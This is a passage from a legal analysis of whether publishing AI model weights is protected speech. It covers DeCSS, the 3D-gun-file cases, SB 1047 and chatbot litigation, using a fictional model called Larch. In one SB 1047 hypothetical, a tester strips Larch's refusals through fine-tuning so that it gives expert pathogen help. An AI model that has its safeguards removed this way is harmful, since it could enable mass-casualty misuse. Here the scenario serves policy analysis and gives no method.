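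A developer could reply that publishing weights is the best way to let researchers learn how a model works. The law professor Orin Kerr criticised this kind of argument in his response to *Junger*, pointing out that handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make the padlock speech. The Second Circuit answered that code differs from a padlock because it is written in a notation that humans can understand. That is a good answer for DeCSS, but it does not help much with weights, which are far harder for humans to understand by reading.

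Rozenshtein allows some exceptions, such as a company publishing weights to protest AI regulation. The First Amendment would apply in that case, but he thinks the government would still win if its rule met the *O'Brien* test.

Even if a court treated weights as speech, much of *Corley* would favour the government, because people can run a model without understanding it and can copy the file indefinitely. Under *Green*, a rule would also not become content-based just because officials test a model to find out what it can do.

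*Corley* is hard to apply to language models because they mostly produce text. If Larch, the fictional model from the first section, could break into a hospital's network on its own, a rule against publishing it for that reason would look a lot like the ban on DeCSS, because the user gives a command and the computer does the harm. If Larch couldn't do this but could write good instructions for growing a pathogen, someone would have to read the instructions, understand them and do the laboratory work, which is how the judges in *Corley* described using a recipe. The government would then be restricting Larch because of the information it gives people, which a court could reasonably call content-based and subject to strict scrutiny. A single rule covering both abilities might therefore be much easier to defend for hacking than for biology.

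Larch is also far more general than DeCSS, which had a single function. Most of Larch's users would write letters or summarise documents with it, so a statute copied from the DMCA probably wouldn't cover it. Such a statute might cover a version fine-tuned and advertised for breaking into networks. To stop the release of Larch itself, a legislature would have to ban models by their capabilities, which would block all the harmless uses too. The government would then find it harder to show that the rule does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A developer could suggest a narrower measure, such as removing dangerous biology from the training data before release. After *Corley*, the developer would be wise to bring evidence that this works.

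*Corley* is a precedent for a ban that courts enforce, and offers much less support for a permit system. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that courts would probably accept a permit requirement for releasing models, even if the First Amendment applies, because an approval process would contain enough procedural safeguards. Whether it does will depend on how the legislature writes the law, since the encryption rules in *Bernstein* were a permit system too.

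But a ban that courts enforce after publication can come too late. Hundreds of websites had started posting DeCSS by the time the studios sued Corley, and an order against one of them could not recall the copies. A court might accept that for film piracy, where an order can still deter the next publisher, but it would be a poor remedy for a model that helps people make a pathogen. Congress could let officials ask a judge to block a dangerous release they learn about in advance. Kaplan did issue such an order before trial, but he later defended the permanent order partly on the ground that it followed a full trial.

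## Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey: files for 3D-printed guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company run by the gun-rights activist Cody Wilson, publishes computer files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol with no serial number. Governments have tried to stop the company from publishing them since 2013, and it says the files are speech. The files are the closest modern parallel to open model weights, because people can download them, use them in a machine and pass on perfect copies.

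On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, ruled against Defense Distributed's challenge to a New Jersey law on sharing files for 3D-printed guns. The judges held that a publisher has to show that its code expresses something before the First Amendment applies, and that Defense Distributed had not done so. They did not decide whether the files are speech.

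### The federal dispute, 2013 to 2018

In May 2013 Defense Distributed posted the design of the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Within days the State Department told the company to take the files down while officials decided whether posting them required an export licence. The department relied on ITAR, the arms-export rules that had also covered Daniel Bernstein's encryption program. The company complied, and in 2015 it sued, calling the demand a prior restraint.

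Defense Distributed first asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would let it publish while the case went on. In 2015 the trial judge treated the files as speech for the purposes of that request, but he denied the injunction because he thought the government would probably satisfy intermediate scrutiny. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the denial by two votes to one. Courts deciding on a preliminary injunction consider who is likely to win and how much a mistaken ruling would harm each side. The majority considered only the harm. It reasoned that publication would leave the files on the internet for good even if the company later lost, while waiting would only delay publication if the company later won. The majority therefore saw no need to decide whether the files were speech.

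Judge Edith Jones dissented because she thought the majority had avoided the main question and the department was using export law to license what Americans published to each other online. She would have treated the rule as a content-based restriction and a prior restraint. The Cato Institute's *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Dep't of State*, about its brief in the appeal, argues that speech does not lose protection just because someone else may use it to break the law.

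The majority's reasoning fits model weights well, because nobody can recall a published model either. If a developer sued over a release ban and asked to publish while the case continued, the government would probably cite it. But the delay the majority called temporary lasted five years, and the case ended without a final ruling on whether the files were speech. If the government can win every early hearing with this argument, it may never have to defend the ban at trial.

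The Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal in January 2018. That summer the State Department agreed to let the company publish, in a settlement that also left the speech question open. Several states, including New Jersey, then persuaded a federal judge in Seattle to block the department from carrying out its side of the settlement, mainly because officials had skipped required procedures.

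### New Jersey's letter and statute

In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general gave Defense Distributed until 1 August to stop publishing the files for use by people in the state. He relied on the state's general laws on public nuisance and negligence. The company took the files off its website and, from August to November, mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards.

In November the legislature passed a law specifically on 3D-printed guns. It makes it a crime to print a gun without a manufacturer's licence, or to distribute certain files to an unlicensed person in New Jersey, including by putting them online. The law covers computer-aided designs, and other code or instructions stored as a digital model, that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun or a gun part. Violating it is now a second-degree crime, which in New Jersey usually means five to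 ten years in prison.

Defense Distributed argued that "may be used" was too vague, since one programmer might be able to use a file that another could not. The Third Circuit disagreed because the law covers a narrow category of files, and whether a given file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact. A law on model weights that copied this wording might be harder to defend. A general model may be used for almost anything, so developers would not know whether a ban on weights that "may be used" to make a weapon covered their model unless the law also specified a test and a score.

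Defense Distributed resumed publishing online in 2020, but it screens visitors and excludes people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. By then people had downloaded the files millions of times, according to its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), a request for Supreme Court review.

The company sued the attorney general in Texas in July 2018. In 2021 the Texas judge transferred those claims to New Jersey. The Fifth Circuit ruled in 2022 that the transfer was wrong, but it no longer had power over the case, so it told the Texas court to ask for the case back. The New Jersey court refused three times. Judge Jones, who had dissented in 2016, wrote the 2022 opinion. That may help explain why the company fought so hard to stay in Texas.

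In 2023 the New Jersey trial judge dismissed the complaint because it contained too little about what the files expressed. He told Defense Distributed what to add, but the company appealed without amending the complaint.

### The Third Circuit's test

Writing for a unanimous panel in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Cheryl Krause (2026) first distinguishes whether the First Amendment covers something, meaning that it applies at all, from whether it protects it, meaning that the speaker wins. In *Corley*, for example, the Second Circuit held that the DVD-unlocking program was partly speech but still upheld the order against posting it. If the First Amendment does not cover a file, the state normally needs only a rational basis for restricting it, and the rules against prior restraint do not apply.

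The company argued that all code is speech and cited the appeals court rulings in *Bernstein*, *Junger* and *Corley*. Krause thought only *Junger* came close to supporting this. The *Bernstein* majority had relied on evidence that cryptographers used source code to communicate, and the judges in *Corley* had asked who was communicating with whom. She rejected *Junger*'s comparison of source code to a musical score because playing or writing music is always expressive, while code can perform a function without communicating anything.

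She also borrowed an argument from Orin Kerr's criticism of *Junger*, that bank robbery is not speech even though robbing a bank may be the best way to teach someone how to do it. If all code were speech, she wrote, laws against spreading ransomware would be suspect too.

The company also argued that its files are information, and that the Supreme Court has described creating and sharing information as speech. The Court did so in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about the sale of doctors' prescribing records. Krause pointed out that the Court had not needed to decide whether the records were speech, because it struck the law down for targeting particular viewpoints.

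She found a better comparison in a 1991 case about a mushroom guide. The Ninth Circuit said in that case that a book contains thought and expression, but a pilot uses an aeronautical chart as a tool, like a compass. This comparison could hurt developers because, although model weights contain a great deal of information, people usually use them to do something instead of studying them.

Krause held that a publisher must show that "the particular use of the code burdened by a regulation" expresses or communicates ideas. Judges should consider:

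- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how its writer or user interacts with it in practice;
- who is communicating through it, and with whom;
- whether it is meant to perform a function, express an idea or do both;
- what it communicates, if anything.

She did not say how much each consideration counts. She also left some doubt about code with mixed purposes, which would include most model weights. The First Amendment does not cover purely functional code "with no expressive purpose, use, or intent", so one sincere expressive purpose might be enough for coverage. But she also quoted the Supreme Court's warning that conduct does not become speech whenever the person doing it means to express an idea, which leaves later judges to reconcile the two statements.

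### Why the complaint failed

A complaint has to allege facts that, if true, would make the claim plausible. Krause found two things missing.

The first was a statement of which files the New Jersey law restricted. The company had listed many formats, including plain text files about federal gun laws, which cannot program a printer. It also mentioned "files concerning" the Liberator. Krause noted that these might be a history of the pistol, which the law does not restrict. This objection seems rather formal, since the company had conceded in its vagueness argument that the law clearly covered some of its files.

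The second and more serious gap was that the company had not explained what the files expressed, even if some of them could program a printer. It said that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value but gave no details, and judges disregard general claims of this kind.

Krause's test suggests what a stronger complaint would contain. The company might have alleged that one file was an editable design of the pistol's frame, that engineers opened it to study how the part handles stress, and that they posted revisions and comments for each other. It could have attached some of those discussions. It would have had much less to say about a file that people load into a printer and never look at.

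Defense Distributed replies that its complaint did contain relevant facts. The complaint alleged that people can use the design files to study and modify objects, and that no file makes a gun without more software, materials and human judgement. Krause quoted part of the second allegation without explaining why it did not help. The point about human judgement deserved an answer, because the judges in *Corley* had given weight to how little a user had to do to run the DVD program. But the allegation describes how people turn the files into guns, with little about the ideas the files convey.

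### "Not shown to be expressive" is different from "not speech"

Some reports overstated the ruling. AmmoLand's *Third Circuit Rules 3D-Printed Gun Files Are Not Protected Speech* (2026) does so in its headline. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, from a gun-control group that supported New Jersey in the case, also claims too much. Krause wrote that the panel had "no occasion" to consider the specific properties of the design and printer files because the complaint did not explain them well enough.

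The judges did not uphold the law under strict or intermediate scrutiny, and they never reached whether it was content-based, a prior restraint or too broad. Another publisher could challenge the same law with a more detailed complaint and might get further. Defense Distributed cannot simply refile, because the judges upheld a dismissal with prejudice, which is final.

Wilson told Courthouse News that the ruling was a "purposeful evasion of the question". In *SAF FILES PETITION FOR REHEARING IN NEW JERSEY 3D PRINTING LAWSUIT* (2026), the Second Amendment Foundation, which sued alongside the company, similarly blamed the dismissal largely on technicalities and "perceived factual deficiencies". By contrast, Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggests the ruling improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for code, because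 the judges accepted that the First Amendment can cover it.

The decision still affects other publishers, because a state in the Third Circuit can now restrict code without giving any First Amendment justification until the publisher explains what the code expresses. A federal judge in Florida adopted the same test two weeks later, although the ruling did not bind courts there. California had sued CTRLPEW, another publisher of gun files, even though its website is outside the state, as AmmoLand's *CTRLPEW Expands Federal Lawsuit, Accuses California Of Policing 3D Gun Speech* (2026) reports. CTRLPEW sued California officials in federal court in Florida and asked for temporary protection. The judge refused because the complaint lacked the facts needed to apply the five considerations. CTRLPEW then tried again with its *First Amended Complaint* (2026).

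### The Supreme Court petition

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in an order dated 10 April 2026 and made public ten days later, according to *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (Knapp, 2026). On 10 August, Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation asked the Supreme Court to take the case.

Their petition raises the questions of whether the New Jersey court could keep the case after the Fifth Circuit held the transfer unlawful, and whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more" or only code with further signs of expression.

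On 18 September, New Jersey waived its right to respond to the petition, according to the Supreme Court's docket, *No. 26-184* (2026). Six days later the Court asked it to respond anyway. The request suggests some interest, since the Court rarely takes a case without one, but a single justice can prompt it, and most petitions still fail after a response. New Jersey filed its brief opposing review on 25 November. The docket has no later entries and shows no decision on whether the Court will hear the case.

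### Is there really a split between the circuits?

The Third and Sixth Circuits disagree about when the First Amendment protects source code, which makes the Supreme Court more likely to take a case on the question. Suppose a company sells the source code of a car's braking system and has no interest in teaching anyone how it works. In Ohio, the company could rely on *Junger* to demand that the state justify any restriction under intermediate scrutiny. In New Jersey, it would first have to show that the code communicates ideas.

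Defense Distributed describes the split between the Sixth and Third Circuits as a dispute about when judges should consider what code does. The Sixth Circuit considers it when weighing the government's reasons, while the Third Circuit considers it when deciding whether the First Amendment applies. This timing determines who must produce evidence first. The government must show under *Junger* that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce it, but it can win under Krause's test before showing any harm.

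It is much less clear whether the disagreement decided this case. The professor in *Junger* wrote source code to show how computers work, so he would probably have passed the Third Circuit's test. Defense Distributed's files are designs and printer files, and Krause doubted that they fit the distinction between source code and object code at all. The petition's question also assumes that the files are "communicative", which the Third Circuit said the company had not shown.

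The company's claim that the Third Circuit also broke with the Second and D.C. Circuits is weaker. Krause's question about who is communicating with whom is close to the Second Circuit's approach in *Corley*, which distinguished communication with people from communication with a computer. The company admits that nobody in *Green*, the D.C. Circuit case, contested that the First Amendment covered the code.

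The company could have avoided much of this difficulty by amending its complaint when the trial judge invited it to. The justices may prefer to wait for a case in which the publisher has described its code in detail. They could also take only the question about the transfer. If the company won on that question, the Third Circuit's judgment would probably be set aside and the Texas courts would begin considering the speech claim, without a Supreme Court ruling on the test for code.

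### Three publishers of model weights

No court has applied Krause's test to model weights. Suppose New Jersey banned publishing the weights of any model that gives expert-level help in making a pathogen, and that Larch, the imaginary model from earlier sections, fell under the ban. The result under Krause's test could depend on who published the weights, even if the files were identical.

The company that developed Larch posts the weights to attract customers to its paid services. Customers load the file into a program and type questions, and nobody reads the weights. A complaint alleging only that Larch was scientifically valuable would probably fail, as Defense Distributed's did. The company could not cite its research paper, source code or description of the model as speech that the ban restricts, because it could still publish them.

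The developer's best argument would be about the choices it made in training Larch. Defense Distributed quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett's remark, in a 2024 case about social media, that an algorithm may "simply implement human beings' inherently expressive choice". The developer could describe how it taught Larch to discuss religion or politics, and attach its written guidance and sample answers, which would give a judge something specific to assess. The state would answer that its rule does not concern how Larch discusses politics. But the ban would stop the developer from publishing the whole file, including behaviour the state does not object to. I expect the complaint to have a reasonable chance if it includes this kind of detail and almost none if it is thin.

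Suppose a university lab trains Larch to study how models store facts, and posts the weights with a paper so that other researchers can repeat its measurements. The audience and the purpose both help the lab. The *Bernstein* majority relied on the use of source code in peer review, as Krause mentioned when she explained that decision. The lab could name other groups that had loaded the weights and confirmed or corrected its results.

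The state would argue that the paper already communicates the ideas, and that handing over a tool is not speech just because the tool is instructive. The lab could answer that readers cannot check the paper's measurements without the weights. That answer would probably be enough to avoid dismissal, though the lab could still lose later. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state could argue that the lab was still free to share Larch privately with vetted researchers, while a public download also gives it to people with no interest in the paper.

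Suppose a protester who thinks the ban is censorship uploads a copy of Larch with a manifesto. The protester clearly intends to express something, but the message comes from defying the ban and would be the same for any banned file. That makes the upload look more like burning a draft card than publishing source code. Judges would then probably ask whether onlookers would understand the message, and the manifesto would help show that they would.

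The protester would still face the *O'Brien* test, and New Jersey would argue that its reason for the ban, the risk from pathogens, is unrelated to the protest. A political motive did not help Defense Distributed much either. The company exists to promote gun rights and claimed that all its files had political value, but the judges wanted to know what particular files expressed.

If only the lab won its case, the ban would do little, because anyone could still download Larch from the lab's page. New Jersey would therefore need evidence about pathogens to defend the ban against the lab, even if it had already defeated the company without any.

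## California's SB 1047: would a release rule for model weights restrict speech?

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing the largest AI models if release carried an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The ban would have covered both offering a hosted model and publishing its weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, so no court ruled on it. But it led legal scholars to debate in detail whether stopping someone from publishing weights restricts speech, and a court would face most of the same questions if a legislature passed a similar law.

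### What developers had to do before release

The final text, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, at a cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe tests for whether the model, or an altered version of it, posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined this to include:

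- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure;
- harm on that scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

Before release, the developer also had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill banned making a model "available for commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use" if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative of it would cause or materially enable critical harm.

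That phrase covered open weights without naming them, since uploading a file to Hugging Face makes a model available for public use. Suppose Larch, the imaginary model from earlier sections, refuses to help with pathogens, but a tester at the company that trained it removes the refusals with an afternoon of fine-tuning, and Larch then gives expert help. The company can decline to offer fine-tuning if it only hosts Larch. But if it publishes the weights, anyone can repeat what the tester did, so the company would have to show that the risk was still reasonable.

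Even the bill's legal defenders Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein accepted in a joint Lawfare article on safety laws that it would stop some open releases, but they were describing an earlier draft. Under that draft, a developer had to certify that it could "reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities or else take precautions that probably weren't possible for an open model. A California Assembly committee analysis proposed removing the exemption for certified models, among other changes. The final text instead required reasonable care, a standard familiar from negligence law, which left more room to argue for an open release.

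The company could also have used an exclusion for information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. If a textbook or a small model already gave the same instructions, harm from Larch's instructions would not have counted. But the exclusion did not treat other covered models as such sources, so the company could not have relied on a rival's earlier release of an equally large model with the same knowledge.

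Unlike the encryption rules in *Bernstein*, SB 1047 did not require an official to approve a release. The bill required the developer to send the attorney general a redacted copy of its protocol and, within 30 days after release, a signed statement of compliance. The attorney general could sue for an injunction, damages and penalties. Penalties were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, and they applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The commentator Zvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, reads the bill as allowing only an injunction in other cases.

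### Shutdown and altered copies

SB 1047 would have required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which it defined as stopping the training of the model and the operation of any copies "controlled by the developer". The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) describes the requirement in similar terms. A company that had published Larch would have had to be able to switch off its own servers, but not copies on thousands of private machines.

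The bill also required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's models if the customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. This rule would not have applied to most people who rented a few machines to run Larch.

The release ban covered the risk from all derivatives, not only from copies under the developer's control. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies altered without fine-tuning. The bill therefore gave the state little power over published copies, but it made the developer consider, before publishing, what other people might do with them.

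Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning Larch with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. A copy fine-tuned with less computing power could still have been a derivative of Larch, and the original company would have had to account for its risks.

As worded, though, this clause on smaller fine-tunes applied only to those that cost more than $10 million. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, $10 million buys about 10²⁵, so the clause would have caught fine-tunes between roughly 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ operations and missed cheaper ones, which are the most likely way to remove a model's refusals. This was probably a drafting mistake, and it might not have mattered much, because the release ban also applied if Larch itself would "materially enable" critical harm. The attorney general could have argued that publishing a model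 whose refusals can be removed in an afternoon did that.

### Objections and the veto

Critics said the bill would stifle innovation and competition, although some thought it did too little. Publishers of open models had particular reason to worry, because their legal risk depended on what other people did with their models. They also could not easily predict what a court would call an unreasonable risk.

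The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil liberties group, had made the general case against such rules in March 2024, in comments to NTIA on federal policy. It argued that small companies depend on free models they can adapt, and that businesses find closed models hard to build on because providers keep changing versions and terms. It also argued that restricting American releases would not stop developers in France, China or the United Arab Emirates from releasing models. CDT considered tests for dangerous capabilities unreliable, and said the amount of computation used in training does not clearly correspond to any specific risk.

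SB 1047 partly addressed the concern about small companies, since a start-up that downloaded a model and spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning it would have had no duties as a developer. But the start-up could still have lost access to new models if large companies stopped publishing them.

Newsom gave different reasons for his veto. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California should act before a catastrophe happened and that the state had a role in addressing national security risks from AI.

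Newsom's veto message does not mention open weights or free speech. He may have had reasons he did not give, and he did point out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But the veto is not evidence that the First Amendment stopped SB 1047. Newsom also objected to the bill's focus on large models, yet SB 53, which California enacted a year later, kept the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and dropped the release ban.

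A developer could still have quoted the governor's complaint about small models to argue in court that SB 1047 was poorly tailored. Under strict scrutiny, a law looks poorly tailored if it restricts one publisher's speech and ignores equally dangerous speech by others.

### Does it matter that nobody writes the weights?

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argue that weights almost never express anything a person means. A training program sets the weights, and developers design general models to answer nearly any question, including with answers that nobody at the company knows about or agrees with. For example, ChatGPT can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, which OpenAI's engineers probably know little about.

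The lawyer Michel Paradis replied in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024) that people decide what a model learns by choosing its training data. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts, he says, would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a social media case in which the Supreme Court said that a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive activity, even when a company uses algorithms to curate enormous amounts of material. Paradis asks why encoding the same material into a model would remove its protection.

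His example is convincing for a model built to express a viewpoint, but less so for one trained on much of the internet. A model also differs from a compilation in what its users see. Social media users see the posts the company selected, and people who buy an anthology read the poems, but nobody who downloads Larch reads its training documents. Paradis's argument supports strong protection for the collection of documents, and a rule against publishing that collection would be much easier to challenge than a rule against publishing the weights.

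Publishing model weights could still be speech even though nobody wrote the numbers. Nobody writes a seismograph's readings either. But if a state forbade a geologist to publish readings that could help people work out whether drilling at a nearby gas field had caused tremors, a court would very likely treat the ban as a restriction on speech.

Rozenshtein anticipates this comparison in his article. He argues that even if the First Amendment protects scientific data, people mainly use weights to make a computer do something, and seldom as a description of the world. That is a better argument, but it no longer depends on who wrote the numbers, so a court that accepted it would have to look at how people use a particular set of weights.

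### Does someone have to be able to read them?

Rozenshtein prints the source code of a toy model next to some of its weights. Anyone who knows the basics of the programming language can follow the code, but even an expert can learn nothing from looking at the weights.

Paradis answers that people cannot read most electronic speech in its raw form. Nobody can hear a song by looking at the marks on a CD, and a digital photograph is a list of numbers until a program displays it. The First Amendment also covers instrumental music, which has no literal meaning.

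But a CD player reproduces the musicians' recording, while a language model produces different text for each prompt. Paradis concedes that a model abstracts its source material far more than a CD does and does not convey a definite idea as a sentence does. He thinks neither point is decisive under existing case law, but he notes that Justice Samuel Alito's separate opinion in *Moody* would reserve strict scrutiny for rules on the expression of particular ideas. If a majority adopted that view, Paradis's case for strict scrutiny would be much weaker.

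The CDT also concedes that people cannot understand weights directly. It says this "may prove to be an important distinction", because the judges in the encryption cases cared that some programmers could read code.

Very small models complicate the argument against protecting model weights as speech. Suppose a statistics textbook prints a model that predicts house prices using ten numbers, a starting price and a weight for each of nine features. The weight for floor area is 2,000, so each extra square metre adds $2,000 to the prediction. A student can calculate a price by hand, and can decide that this weight is too high. Banning that page would plainly restrict speech.

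Weights can therefore be speech, and the reason for treating Larch differently has to be its size and use. Rozenshtein accepts that no clear line divides the spectrum between weights that are speech and weights that are not. The textbook doesn't help Larch's developer much, because a reader could state the meaning of almost none of Larch's billions of numbers. Legislators would not have to say where on the spectrum speech begins, since a threshold of 10²⁶ operations is far above what it takes to train a model that fits on a page.

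### Instructions, data and dangerous capabilities

Rozenshtein describes weights as instructions to a machine. Paradis thinks the instructions are in the program that performs the calculations, and the weights are data it uses. The distinction matters to him because courts have usually applied the more lenient *O'Brien* test to instructions. If weights are data that encode speech, he argues, restrictions on them should face strict scrutiny. The CDT similarly compares weights to a very complex database.

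Paradis is right about the technology, but his legal conclusion does not easily follow. Navigation charts are also data, and the Third Circuit used them as an example of information that people treat as a tool in its 2026 ruling on gun files.

Paradis's distinction would also produce odd results for safety law. He argues for strict scrutiny only for models of language and assumes that models of Go moves or protein folding get only the protection that scientific data gets. Congress could then restrict a protein-design model more easily than a chatbot that gave the same help in designing a toxin. Paradis would allow rules on the algorithms that run a model, but people can run many models with the same program, which does nothing dangerous without the weights. He would also allow laws against AI systems that generate instructions for making illegal drugs, but with a downloaded model the state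 would have to find the person running it, probably after the harm.

The joint article mainly argues that SB 1047 restricted weights because of what they do, an approach that the DVD and digital-lock cases support. Yet the bill's wording shows how hard it is to separate what a language model does from the information it gives people. The bill counted damage from a cyberattack that a model carried out and from one for which the model gave "precise instructions". To apply the provision on instructions, and the exclusion for information available elsewhere, officials would have had to compare the model's answers with what was already in libraries and on websites. That is much closer to judging content than checking whether a program unlocks a DVD is.

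If a court did call part of the bill content-based, the joint article's fallback is that the Supreme Court allows some restrictions on very dangerous speech, such as speech that forms part of a crime or gives material help to foreign terrorists. But those cases mostly involve people who knew which crime or group they were helping. A company that publishes a general model usually has no particular criminal in mind, even if it knows that some criminals will use the file. Paradis himself says that some national security laws have survived strict scrutiny, and a ban limited to proven help with pathogens might too.

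### The people who want to use the model

Rozenshtein says a ban on distributing model weights might violate users' free-speech rights, even though the weights are unreadable. He compares them to a video game, which people get as object code that almost nobody reads. He does not think this code is itself protected, but he accepts that the government could not ban the game's sale, because that would violate the rights of people who want to play it.

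He doubts that this matters much, since most people use closed models or reach a model through the cloud. The CDT focuses more on users. It cites Supreme Court rulings that people have a right to receive information and ideas, and argues that users in effect read weights by running them. It calls weights "arguably more expressive" than encryption code because a user can get a vast range of text or images from them.

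A hosted model is good enough for someone who wants help with a letter, but it is a poor substitute for open weights if the user is a hospital with confidential records or a novelist whose provider refuses to write violent scenes. The Center for Democracy & Technology also worries that a few closed providers could decide what knowledge and expression people get through AI. But users would still have every open model that the state had not restricted. A right to receive ideas gives them a strong claim to some capable model, but a much weaker claim to one that helps people grow pathogens.

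Suppose a game contained a hidden program that broke into hospital networks. The state could ban that version, and the maker could sell the game without the program. Larch's developer cannot remove one ability as cleanly, because fine-tuning may bring it back and retraining is expensive. A ban on Larch would therefore take away its harmless uses too. That loss would be the users' best argument under intermediate scrutiny, which courts often apply to rules on tools for expression, according to the joint article.

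### Publishing weights as science

The CDT argues that the encryption cases apply to the extent that the government tries to stop people from sharing scientific knowledge. It says that outsiders can study open models in more depth, and that companies that fail to protect marginalised groups should not control who may research their models.

Interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal calculations produce its answers, is a harder case for Rozenshtein. Suppose a lab finds 5,000 numbers in Larch that store facts about capital cities, and changing them makes Larch say that Lyon is the capital of France. A reader who has the lab's paper and those numbers can understand something about them. The joint article's claim that nobody can read weights may become less true as this research improves.

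However, the lab could print the 5,000 numbers in an appendix, and a release ban on the whole model would not cover them. Readers could learn the finding from the excerpt without getting a working model. They would still need the complete file to check the finding, as with the university lab in the previous section. The state could again point to private access as an alternative, and the CDT itself lists researcher access before publication as one way to reduce risk. The free-speech argument is stronger for the harmless excerpt than for the complete file.

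### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The dispute over users' rights reached a federal court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself, alleging that he had become dependent on a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. The companies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the suit, and their main free-speech argument relied on users' right to receive the chatbot's words.

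On 21 May 2025, Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* continue. Goldman recounts in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". Courthouse News went further than her words when it reported that she had said language models are not speech. She wanted to know how a chatbot resembles the films and games that courts have protected, and she thought the companies had only asserted that it does.

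The judge did let Character Technologies rely on its users' rights, as the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University noted. She also allowed product-liability claims about defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not about the ideas expressed in it.

Goldman, a law professor, thought the order was badly wrong. He argued that words strung together are speech by definition and that the real question was who was speaking. He also thought that nobody could separate an app's defects from its content, because design choices are part of the company's expression. He pointed to an Illinois judge who had rejected, largely on First Amendment grounds, claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also criticised the order.

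Outside groups argued both sides in briefs. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, said that a model's output lacks human intent because the model generates text statistically. EFF (2025) argued in a joint brief with the CDT that output can reflect the choices of both the company and the user. It warned that if output had no protection, the government might ban chatbots that criticise it. The joint Lawfare article agrees that such a ban would be unconstitutional, so the dispute is mainly about safety rules that do not target a viewpoint.

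After the order, Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, urged Conway in a brief to agree so that a higher court could settle the question (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*). She refused in July 2025, partly because the case would have gone forward even if the companies won the appeal, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025). The family later settled, and Mealey's *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (2026) reported the dismissal on 9 January 2026. No appeals court reviewed the order, and a trial judge's refusal to dismiss a case does not bind other judges.

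The order concerned a hosted chatbot's replies. Neither it nor any of the code cases from *Bernstein* to *Defense Distributed* decided whether model weights are speech. If a later court held that chatbot replies are speech, the weights would not automatically be speech too. But Larch's users could still argue that a ban on its weights restricts speech, as a ban on printing presses would restrict newspapers. If a court held that the replies were not speech, users would lose most of their argument, and developers would have to rely on their own choices in training or on scientific exchange.

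*Garcia* could help a company that publishes weights for commercial reasons, because Judge Conway let a company assert its users' rights without first deciding whether the company was speaking. *Defense Distributed* lost in the Third Circuit because it had not shown what its files expressed. A publisher of Larch could say that people download the file to ask questions and read the answers, a far more communicative use than loading a pistol design into a printer. The state would then ask who is communicating with those readers, since Larch is not a person and its developer never saw the answers.

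## US federal measures of 2025 and 2026 that exempt published weights

The federal government has twice drawn up controls for the most capable AI models and exempted those whose weights anyone can download. The Commerce Department did this in a January 2025 export rule, which it withdrew before companies had to comply. The White House did it in a voluntary testing framework that officials described to companies on 4 August 2026. Officials justified the exemptions by citing economics, competition and the relative weakness of open models, while the free-speech explanation comes mainly from commentators. In June 2026, between the two measures, the government restricted two of Anthropic's hosted models, and a single letter was enough to take them offline.

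### The export rule of January 2025

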